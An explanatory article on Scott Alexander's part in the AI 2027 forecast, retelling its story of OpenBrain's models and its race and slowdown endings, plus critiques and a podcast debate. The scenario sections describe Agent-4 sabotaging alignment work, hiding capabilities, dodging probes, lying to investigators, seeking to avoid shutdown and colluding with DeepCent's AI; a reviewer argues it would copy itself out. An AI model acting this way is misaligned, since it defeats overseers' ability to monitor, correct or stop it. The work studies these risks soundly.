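# Scott Alexander and the AI 2027 scenario

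## How Scott Alexander joined the project and what he wrote

AI 2027 is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, told mostly month by month. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on 3 April 2025 under five names: Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo led the work. Alexander is a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who blogs under a pen name about science, medicine, philosophy and politics. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since January 2021.

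The scenario is about the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, and then of superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task. Its authors think superintelligence could follow AGI quickly because of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Their main worry is that such an AI might be misaligned, with goals that differ from those its developers tried to give it. This can happen because developers train a model's behaviour rather than program it line by line. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but cannot check whether the training worked.

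### The 2021 forecast

AI 2027 is a sequel to *What 2026 looks like*, in which Kokotajlo (2021) imagined the history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given to write 2023, and continued year by year. He argued that most authors start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future.

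Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, went back over the post with him five years later. The main results of that review, in Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, look like this:

| Prediction in the 2021 post | Year given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers the cost within about a year | 2023 | Costs passed $100 million and revenue was high enough |
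| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The controls came in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse and the factories were late |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | An AI named Cicero did so in 2022, though its opponents did not know it was an AI |
| AI propaganda helps to split the internet into rival territories | 2024–2026 | Largely did not happen |
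| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Happened |

Kokotajlo's most impressive correct prediction in *What 2026 looks like* was that models would write notes to themselves on the way to an answer. This is close to what the field now calls chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers. He also described "bureaucracies", groups of models that call on and check one another, which resemble today's AI agents. His error about propaganda is bigger than it looks as one row of a table, because that theme fills much of the post's 2024 and 2026 entries. Overall, the post predicted how the technology would develop better than how society would take it up.

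The predictions in Kokotajlo's post have held up well, but most of the people who assessed them were sympathetic. Alexander wrote "He got it all right" in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, but partly retracted this in the next paragraph. When he repeated the praise on a podcast, Kokotajlo said Alexander was overhyping the post, which had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong. Collier, a friend of Alexander's, calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Collier's review is a conversation with Kokotajlo, who conceded that his predictions about chip factories were too vague to score properly.

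The post stops at 2026. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he was posting the first five years to get feedback and would continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." On the day AI 2027 came out, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that he had in fact reached 2027, where AI was starting to automate AI research. He said he found it too confusing, "basically chickened out" and deleted the last chapter.

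### The break with OpenAI

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. According to *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column in The Star, he wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to AGI might unfold. Alexander writes that the job limited what Kokotajlo could say in public, and the promised sequel never appeared.

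Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. In an email to colleagues, quoted in a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, he said he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. OpenAI's standard leaving papers contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company, and staff who refused to sign it risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that it would drop the clause and release former employees from it.

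Kokotajlo's account near the end of the Patel interview is less heroic than other people's. He and his wife discussed whether to sign for a while and took legal advice. There was a strong case for signing and then criticising OpenAI anyway, since the company would hardly dare to sue. He expected a small news story, and he was afraid the whole time, mostly of breaking the law by accident. His forecast also played a part, because the extra money mattered less to him if a superintelligent transformation was likely by the end of the decade.

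Alexander told Patel that people often say nobody in AI is trustworthy because everyone has a financial stake in the hype, but Kokotajlo had tried to give up millions to say what he believed. Alexander took this as a very strong sign of "honesty and competence". It is good evidence of honesty, because it shows that Kokotajlo believed his forecast enough to act on it, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right.

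### The team, and how Alexander came in

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the missing sequel. Its staff, going by the AI Futures Project's *About Us* and Alexander's announcement, were these:

- Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and who had earlier worked on an AI research assistant.
- Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, after doing safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
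- Romeo Dean, a master's student in computer science at Harvard who specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips.
- Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer, who also helps to run Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Vollmer commented on drafts, helped to run exercises and helped to build the website, but is not on the scenario's byline.

The team asked Alexander to help with the writing, and he has volunteered part-time since October 2024. He told Patel that he already knew several of them and that many were "kind of my heroes"; he had once written a blog post about Kokotajlo's opinions. After the stand against OpenAI, he felt he could not say no. He said he also joined because he had always wanted to help make AI go well and had only written about it until then.

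The forecast itself also helped persuade Alexander to join. When he first read it, it was "a giant, giant spreadsheet" with no prose. He had been thinking about these questions for ten or fifteen years, and he said that a specific sequence of events made them far more concrete. For instance, an arms race with China had been one worry among others, but in the spreadsheet he could see the situation that would produce one, and it looked obvious to him.

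### How the team wrote the text

The team used Kokotajlo's method from 2021. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and did it again. They say they were not aiming at any particular outcome. They reached the bleak ending first and later added a more hopeful branch, which went through several versions.

The team drew on tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out a crisis. Their game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outdoes its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that moment because they regard it as the last point where the story is anything close to a robust prediction. After it, governments start to consider extreme moves and the games diverge. Most end in superintelligence, some include an invasion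 of Taiwan, and a few reach a world war. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

The scenario's front page cites about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people. The team's other page gives the number of exercises as "more than a dozen" in one paragraph and "over 30" in another, and mentions hundreds of reviewers, so the figures are approximate. The reviewers who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the field's claims.

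The website also carries long research supplements, which influenced the story to varying degrees. Lifland described how in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety. The team did most of its forecasts of computing power early and used them directly in the story. For the goals an AI might end up with, they listed hypotheses and used the most likely one. Most of the work on when the big milestones would arrive, and how fast one would follow another, came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. That work had some effect on the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland said the supplements on these topics otherwise mainly explained reasoning that was already in the text.

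### Who did what

According to the website's credits, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean "wrote the content of the scenario and endings", and Alexander "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style". The credits include a joke that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes his job as "some writing and publicity work" and says he can take no credit for the forecast, nor even for "the lion's share of the writing and publicity". Taken literally, this is a smaller role than the credits give him, since someone who rewrote the whole text would have written much of it.

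Lifland's account is the most detailed, and on this point it supports the website. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, though all three worked on every part of the story. Dean worked part-time, made the forecasts of computing power and security, and helped with those parts of the scenario. Towards the end, Larsen did much of the drafting while Lifland worked on the supplements. Lifland estimates that Alexander spent substantially less time on the project than anyone else on the byline, including Dean. But Alexander rewrote "a few drafts", including the final one, and Lifland thinks he was probably a very large contributor to the project's success.

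Alexander joined about six months before publication and went through the text more than once. The column in The Star gives a simpler account, in which the group honed hundreds of predictions for nearly a year and then brought in a writer. That is roughly right, but it makes his work sound like a finishing touch.

The word "writing" most likely refers to different work in each account, which would explain why they seem to conflict. The other four invented the events, settled the numbers, drafted the chapters and wrote the supplements, which was most of the labour. Alexander then reworked the prose that readers see. His disclaimer may also be ordinary modesty. The credits don't show who wrote which passage, so they give no basis for assuming that a particular good line in AI 2027 is his.

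### Transitional fossils

Alexander told Patel that people find it crazy when the heads of AI companies predict AGI in three years and superintelligence in five, because the chatbots they know can do a web search and little else. The scenario's prose was meant to provide the "transitional fossils". In biology, these are the remains of intermediate creatures, which make it believable that one kind of animal turned into another. AI 2027 tries to describe the steps between today's chatbots and superintelligence so that the strange events "feel earned" when they come.

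Two passages illustrate the style of AI 2027. The entry for early 2026 explains that an AI can know more facts than any human and still fail at simple tasks that take a long time. It compares the AI to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", so anyone who has worked in an office can see why a company would want it and why the company could not leave it unsupervised for a day. In the entry for late 2026, the public has accepted that AI is the next big thing but is arguing over how big: "Bigger than social media? Bigger than smartphones? Bigger than fire?" The joke summarizes public opinion in three short questions, moving from a familiar comparison to an outlandish one.

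The same vividness makes some readers distrust the scenario. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of AI 2027 had felt like science fiction. Kokotajlo replied that stories complement ordinary forecasting rather than replace it. A full story is bound to get many things wrong, but writing one out shows whether the steps follow from one another, and sometimes the author finds plot holes that can't be fixed. The Times columnist worried that a team looking for a dramatic story would overlook duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves as it should.

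Lifland sees the opposite danger. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, and over several years the story will become much calmer than the real world would probably be. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland now thinks they probably did not go far enough.

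## The scenario and its two endings

AI 2027 tells one story up to October 2027 and then splits into two endings. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, because the authors did not want to single out a real company. OpenBrain's American rivals trail it by three to nine months. At publication, the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later.

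### From clumsy assistants to automated research

In mid-2025 companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents bungle enough tasks that few people use them. Coding agents do better, sometimes saving programmers days of work. OpenBrain wants to use them for AI research, reasoning that if AI can do this work, the company with the best AI will also improve the fastest. It builds the largest data centres in the world and trains its next model, Agent-1, to be especially good at research.

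China's leaders respond in mid-2026. Chip export controls have left the country with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so the government pools its best researchers around DeepCent and sends most new chips to one heavily guarded site. China still lags in algorithms, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. After the theft, anyone in Washington or at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to explain why that wouldn't let China win.

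Thousands of copies of Agent-2 now work on research, and their discoveries lead to Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, meaning it can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can't usefully contribute. In July the company announces it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3, which is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Agent-4 follows in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human.

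The AI Futures Project trusts the early part of the scenario more than the rest. The entries for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing everyone at everything, and the team thought this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than they described.

### The progress multiplier

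The team measures the speed-up with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain learns as much in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's main research model | Progress multiplier |
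|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 |

In March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet research goes only four times faster, because extra coders bring diminishing returns and coding is only one part of research. Even in September, when 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits their progress.

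The multiplier also applies to only part of AI progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and AI research does not speed up the supply of chips. At a multiplier of 10, overall progress is about 5.5 times the normal rate (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

A high multiplier makes progress reach its limits sooner but doesn't remove them. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a certain model every year and would hit the limits of this progress after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would halve the cost every 3.65 days and hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

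The team used the same reasoning to forecast takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence. They estimated how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time to account for AI help. In the race ending, takeoff lasts from March to December 2027. The result depends heavily on the estimates of human time and AI speedup, and nobody had observed a tenfold speedup when the team made them.

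### Neuralese, and what goes wrong with Agent-4

One of the breakthroughs behind Agent-3 is neuralese, reasoning that a model passes along as vectors of numbers instead of text. Ordinary models reason by writing words and reading them back. The AI Futures Project compares them to a person with no short-term memory who has to write down every thought.

Each word or piece of a word that a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one number inside the network. The vectors that the network computes along the way contain several thousand numbers, so feeding a whole vector back into the network instead of a single word could carry over 1,000 times more information.

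Neuralese matters to the plot because people can't read it. When a model reasons in text, researchers can get a good idea of what it is thinking from its chain of thought. Agent-3 thinks in neuralese, so they have to ask it to summarise its thoughts or try to decode the vectors with poor tools. By September, Agent-3 is supposed to supervise Agent-4, but it can't read Agent-4's neuralese either.

As far as the team knew in April 2025, no leading company used neuralese in its best models, because it makes training less efficient. A normal model can practise predicting every word of a known sentence at once, whereas a model with neuralese must go through it one word at a time. The team guessed that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027. They also listed substitutes that would have a similar effect, such as models that learn to reason in an artificial language. But they conceded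 that if the AIs automating research still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

OpenBrain tries to control its models' goals with a Spec, a written document of goals and rules it trains them to follow. Agent-1's Spec combines vague aims, such as assisting the user, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's PDF edition, a model has internalised the Spec in the right way only if it pursues all the goals in it and no others, and obeys the rules in every circumstance. A model might instead follow the Spec only while doing so helps it achieve something else.

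Agent-4 fails in this second way. Most of its training rewards success at hard tasks, and only a small part rewards honesty. Outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, the training process can't distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. Similar training made Agent-3 dishonest but not hostile. Agent-4 goes further and wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who treats regulations as an annoyance on the way to profit. Agent-4 plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the Spec.

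OpenBrain catches Agent-4, but only on circumstantial evidence. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and models often behave oddly for harmless reasons. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, though, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

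In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to run the project. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The scenario splits into its two endings at the committee's vote.

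### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs go away because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain leaves its older models in place as monitors, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 sides with Agent-5.

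In November China's leader, who is now scared of misalignment, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Agent-5 spends the following months making itself indispensable to officials, generals and members of Congress.

AI 2027 deliberately doesn't give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, since readers would find that hard to believe. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, with better advice and faster answers than any human lobbyist. According to AI 2027, this part of the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because most of the people it deals with already want to believe that it is safe. The scenario puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027.

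In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, each convince their own military that the other side is building terrible weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that such an economy could double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for today's. It points out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

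The two AIs have already secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs. For a while life is very good, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. By 2030 the robot economy needs the land that people live on, and Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and the survivors with drones.

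### The slowdown ending

In this branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate. The half a million copies now have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read, and they struggle to keep their earlier lies consistent.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its pool of experts fivefold. The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. All the copies claim the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another under detailed questioning. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read and edit the inner workings of AI models, and that it hid this so it could shape Agent-5.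 OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

The next model, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English, and OpenBrain does not train that reasoning to look nice. This slows progress a lot, since Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by that point. Safer-1 is also misaligned, because its training is largely the same, but people can see any serious plotting in its chain of thought.

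OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent, so the president uses the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that gives the government powers over industry, to shut down the projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. The rivals' leaders join an enlarged committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials. Some members fantasise about using the AIs to seize power. But the AIs' reasoning is readable, which makes secret loyalties hard to hide, and every member can see the logs of what the others ask the AIs.

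By January 2028 researchers have tried many training methods on Safer-1 and compared its thoughts with the Spec each time. The result is Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. Safer-3 follows in February, with a multiplier of 200 and reasoning that Safer-2 can follow but people no longer can. In April Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, since AIs wrote most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, but the project continues because DeepCent is close behind.

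In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to sell out China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The two AIs draw up a public peace treaty that hides their real bargain, and an AI named Consensus-1 is again meant to enforce it. Around 2030 China's government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and a world government forms that is called the United Nations but controlled by the United States.

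People survive and live well in this ending, but the committee still has final control of the AIs. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee gives up that power. Members who dislike permanent rule might warn Congress, or they might lose a power struggle to members who accept it.

### What separates the two branches

Two changed votes would reverse the committee's decision, but voting to slow down only gives humanity more time. Humanity survives because the outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying, OpenBrain gives up neuralese even though that makes its AI much slower, and the government gives the company enough chips to recover. If any of these had not happened, the slowdown would probably have ended the same way as the race.

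The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. By February 2028 the president is again trying to beat China outright, after Safer-3 has set out a compromise as one of his options.

The two endings have different outcomes but share many events. In both, fear of losing leads the United States and China to put AIs in charge of factories and weapons, China's AI turns out to be misaligned, and AIs negotiate a treaty whose real terms most people never learn. By the end, humans have to trust a superintelligence that they can't verify themselves. In the slowdown ending, that trust turns out to be justified because of work they did while they could still read the thoughts of its predecessors.

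### What the authors think of the endings

The team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They describe this ending as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, intense technical work and decent people winning the power struggles, and did not mean it as a plan. They think the committee is right to vote for the slowdown, but they don't endorse many of the later choices, and they say the ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easy alignment will be. They added that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be aiming for something similar, and invited both companies to write their own scenarios.

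The team made its actual recommendations in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it called for an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### The response on MIRI's site

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the safety group where Larsen used to work, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a long review by one author who was not speaking for the institute. The reviewer praises the scenario and calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented", but says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The reviewer shares the team's basic fears, so the review is a poor test of whether an AI like Agent-4 would be misaligned at all. It is more useful for checking whether the slowdown makes sense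 if one accepts the rest of the story.

The main objection is that Agent-4 would escape before the vote. AI 2027 says that Agent-4 has no reason to leave its data centre, since it will gain more power by appearing trustworthy. The reviewer answers that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027, will know that a committee might shut it down, and will copy itself elsewhere as a precaution. This is a good point, and the scenario strengthens it. As early as January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Agent-4 is far more capable and is in charge of security. It could still decide that escaping is too risky, because getting caught would ruin its plan, but the slowdown only works if it stays.

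The reviewer also doubts that political leaders would take misalignment so seriously, and expects that leaders, who are used to managing people, would ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. If one country stopped and went back to weaker models, its rival would overtake it. If both stopped, people who wanted to continue would move their projects abroad. The reviewer thinks only a worldwide moratorium could work, and that it would be extremely hard to get.

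The reviewer also objects to how OpenBrain produces Safer-2. The researchers try many training methods and keep the ones that lead to good-looking thoughts. The reviewer warns that selecting hard for AIs that seem safe is risky even if nobody trains the chain of thought directly, because it can favour models that hide their bad thoughts over models that don't have any.

Some of the reviewer's complaints apply to both endings. The real companies are much closer together than OpenBrain and its rivals are, neuralese needs a breakthrough that may not come by 2027, and a superintelligence in full control would not need biological weapons to get rid of people.

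The same essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Thoughts on AI 2027*, and members of the team replied in the comments. One agreed that the race had become closer than he had realised, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to lead by a couple of months in a few years. The team also accepted that the story overemphasised humanoid robots and that the reviewer's alternatives to biological weapons were plausible. The reviewer guessed that Alexander was behind the dramatic language, and quoted a line about the problem being real and the fixes not working. A co-author replied that the guess was mostly right, but that he had written that line himself.

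The AI Futures Project later changed its mind about a single company dominating. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which enter 2027 only one month behind it. The story departs from the slowdown ending when OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

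## The April 2025 launch: the Dwarkesh Patel interview and Alexander's own conclusions

Patel released his interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo on 3 April 2025, the same day as the scenario. It runs for about three hours and was Alexander's first podcast appearance. Patel was sceptical going into the interview, and had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing.

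Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he doesn't usually do podcasts but hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. He compared himself to a concerned Hollywood actor discussing the Ethiopian famine with an aid expert. He also suggested a drinking game, with a sip whenever Patel asked about a bottleneck and a shot whenever Kokotajlo answered that the model already included it. Near the end of the interview, Alexander told Patel that Slate Star Codex had grown very gradually, since only about 1% of the people who read a viral post stayed. He said the other way to find an audience was to go on a big podcast and get the New York Times to write about you.

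The joke understates Alexander's part in the conversation, because he answers many of the objections himself. But he often defends a faster future than the one he expects. About eighty minutes in, he says there is only about a 20% chance that things will go as fast as they do in AI 2027. That speed is Kokotajlo's estimate, and Alexander is defending it against someone who thinks it impossible. This matches his launch post, which describes the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

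### Why AI had made so few discoveries

Patel had earlier asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models that have memorised almost everything people have written down hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the question in full. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and find a cure. He said nobody had given him a good answer. In the interview he gave the example of someone who noticed that a lack of magnesium affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and so proposed magnesium supplements as a treatment.

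Alexander replied that humans can't do this either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that all four come from an old root meaning luck until they read it in an etymological dictionary. Checking a connection that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

Patel answered with the example of David Anthony, who wrote *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. Anthony saw that languages in India and Europe share words for things like wheels and carts. Since that technology is only about 6,000 years old, he reasoned that the languages must descend from those of a single group. Genetic evidence for such a group, the Yamnaya, appeared about a decade later. Patel added that Alexander makes connections like this on his blog for a living.

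This counterexample works against Alexander's first answer, which shows only that people miss most connections. His second answer is better. Anthony had thought about the subject for years, and Alexander thinks discoveries come from applying good rules of thumb until one happens to work. Without such rules, someone who knows 20,000 words would have to compare about 200 million pairs. Alexander suggested setting up an AI agent to go through the pairs, note the similar ones on a scratch pad and think harder when a pattern appeared. He didn't think anyone had tried this, and expected an AI would need better rules of thumb to make it work.

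Kokotajlo replied that people should ask what a model was trained to do, and that training it to predict text does little to make it look for new connections. Patel said that such discoveries would be extremely valuable, so if nobody had trained a model to make them, the training must be hard. He took that as a reason to expect AGI later. Kokotajlo agreed that it was hard, but in the scenario, AIs master coding first and then use the extra speed to solve problems like this one. Alexander suggested thinking of the forecast as 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress squeezed into 2027 and 2028. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the intelligence explosion to solve the discovery problem, and Patel also doubted the intelligence explosion.

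*LLM Daydreaming*, a later essay on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, takes up Patel's question and proposes something close to Alexander's scratch pad. A program repeatedly draws two random facts from a store, one model looks for a link between them, and another model scores the result. Good ideas go back into the store, where they can combine with others. Almost all pairs would be useless, so the search might cost up to about 20 times as much as ordinary use. The essay also notes that models don't learn from what they do after training, and compares them to people with amnesia.

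In May 2026 an OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Timothy Gowers, who wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) with Alon, Bloom and six others, thinks AI's encyclopaedic knowledge makes it good at finding surprising connections, so the premise of Patel's question no longer holds.

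Patel also saw that his question could support the opposite conclusion. If general intelligence is all that AIs lack, then once they have it, their enormous memories should let them make a great many discoveries. Kokotajlo admitted that the scenario mostly leaves this out and might therefore show progress happening too slowly.

### Whether more researchers would speed things up

Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back. His friends at the leading companies told him that only 20 to 30 people on a core team made the big algorithmic discoveries. If extra people were so valuable, he argued, Google would move all its best staff onto the problem, and OpenAI would hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard. He added that although Napoleon was said to be worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons would not have been worth 400,000.

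Kokotajlo accepted nearly all of this. He listed four inputs to AI research:

- the number of researchers
- the speed at which each one thinks
- the computing power available for experiments
- research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them

In the scenario, adding researchers or making them think faster soon makes little difference, and by mid-2027 progress depends mainly on research taste and computing power. Kokotajlo guessed that automating coding would make algorithmic progress 5 times faster, and that automating all of the research would make it 25 times faster.

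He also applied the estimate to the past. He thought that with superhuman coders from 2017, algorithms would have improved about 5 times faster and AI as a whole about 2.5 times faster, so the eight years of progress up to 2025 would have taken a little over three. Patel found that plausible, but asked how a fivefold speed-up could become a thousandfold one within a year.

Kokotajlo's answer deals with the objection about headcount because his estimate relies on taste instead, which is much harder to measure. His evidence is that small companies with a clear vision have repeatedly beaten large ones with more staff and computing power. This supports the idea that good judgement can make up for having fewer experiments, but it can't show whether an AI with excellent taste would speed up research by 25 times or by 5.

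Patel also raised a more general objection, that the idea is so wild one should start by giving it a 0.01% chance and demand extremely strong evidence. Alexander replied that there is no neutral forecast in which nothing happens. AI has been improving steadily for years, so someone who expects it to stop also has to say why. He added that growth had already sped up enormously over human history. On one model, more people had more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further, until birth rates fell around 1960 and broke the loop. AIs that companies can copy at will would restart it.

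He is right that a forecast of no change needs reasons too. But Patel could accept steady progress and still doubt a thousandfold speed-up. Steady progress would lead to that speed-up only if the feedback loop is strong enough, which was the point in dispute.

### Intelligence against accumulated culture

Alexander had reviewed the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book on cultural evolution, *The Secret of Our Success*, and Patel had recently interviewed Henrich. Henrich argues that humans succeed less through individual intelligence than through knowledge they build up by trial and error and pass on. European explorers, for example, starved where local people found plenty to eat. This raises the question of why a very intelligent AI should be able to quickly develop centuries' worth of technology.

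Alexander called the comparison unfair, because the Aboriginal Australians had a head start of 50,000 years. A team of ethnobotanists, scientists who study how people use plants, could go to Australia with modern equipment and learn which plants are safe in far less time. A superintelligence would likewise start behind, but it would learn more from each example, think faster and divide the work among hundreds of thousands of copies.

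Alexander's example of the ethnobotanists is good evidence that intelligence makes a difference, but it is less useful for deciding how much, because their methods and instruments are themselves the product of centuries of accumulated culture. An AI would inherit the same culture, which helps Alexander's case. Still, doing better than people had in 50,000 years falls well short of showing that an AI could fit decades of progress into one year.

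Patel used the same idea against the AI workforce. He argued that early humans on the savannah, however clever, couldn't have invented the joint-stock company, because it took a long history of social experiments. A million AIs that had never worked together might need a similar period to learn how to run an organisation. Alexander replied that companies would train their AIs to cooperate, that copies with the same goals would resemble ants or bees more than rival humans, and that the AIs would also have read all the management books. He compared their situation to starting a business with a hundred close friends who agree on everything and would never betray you.

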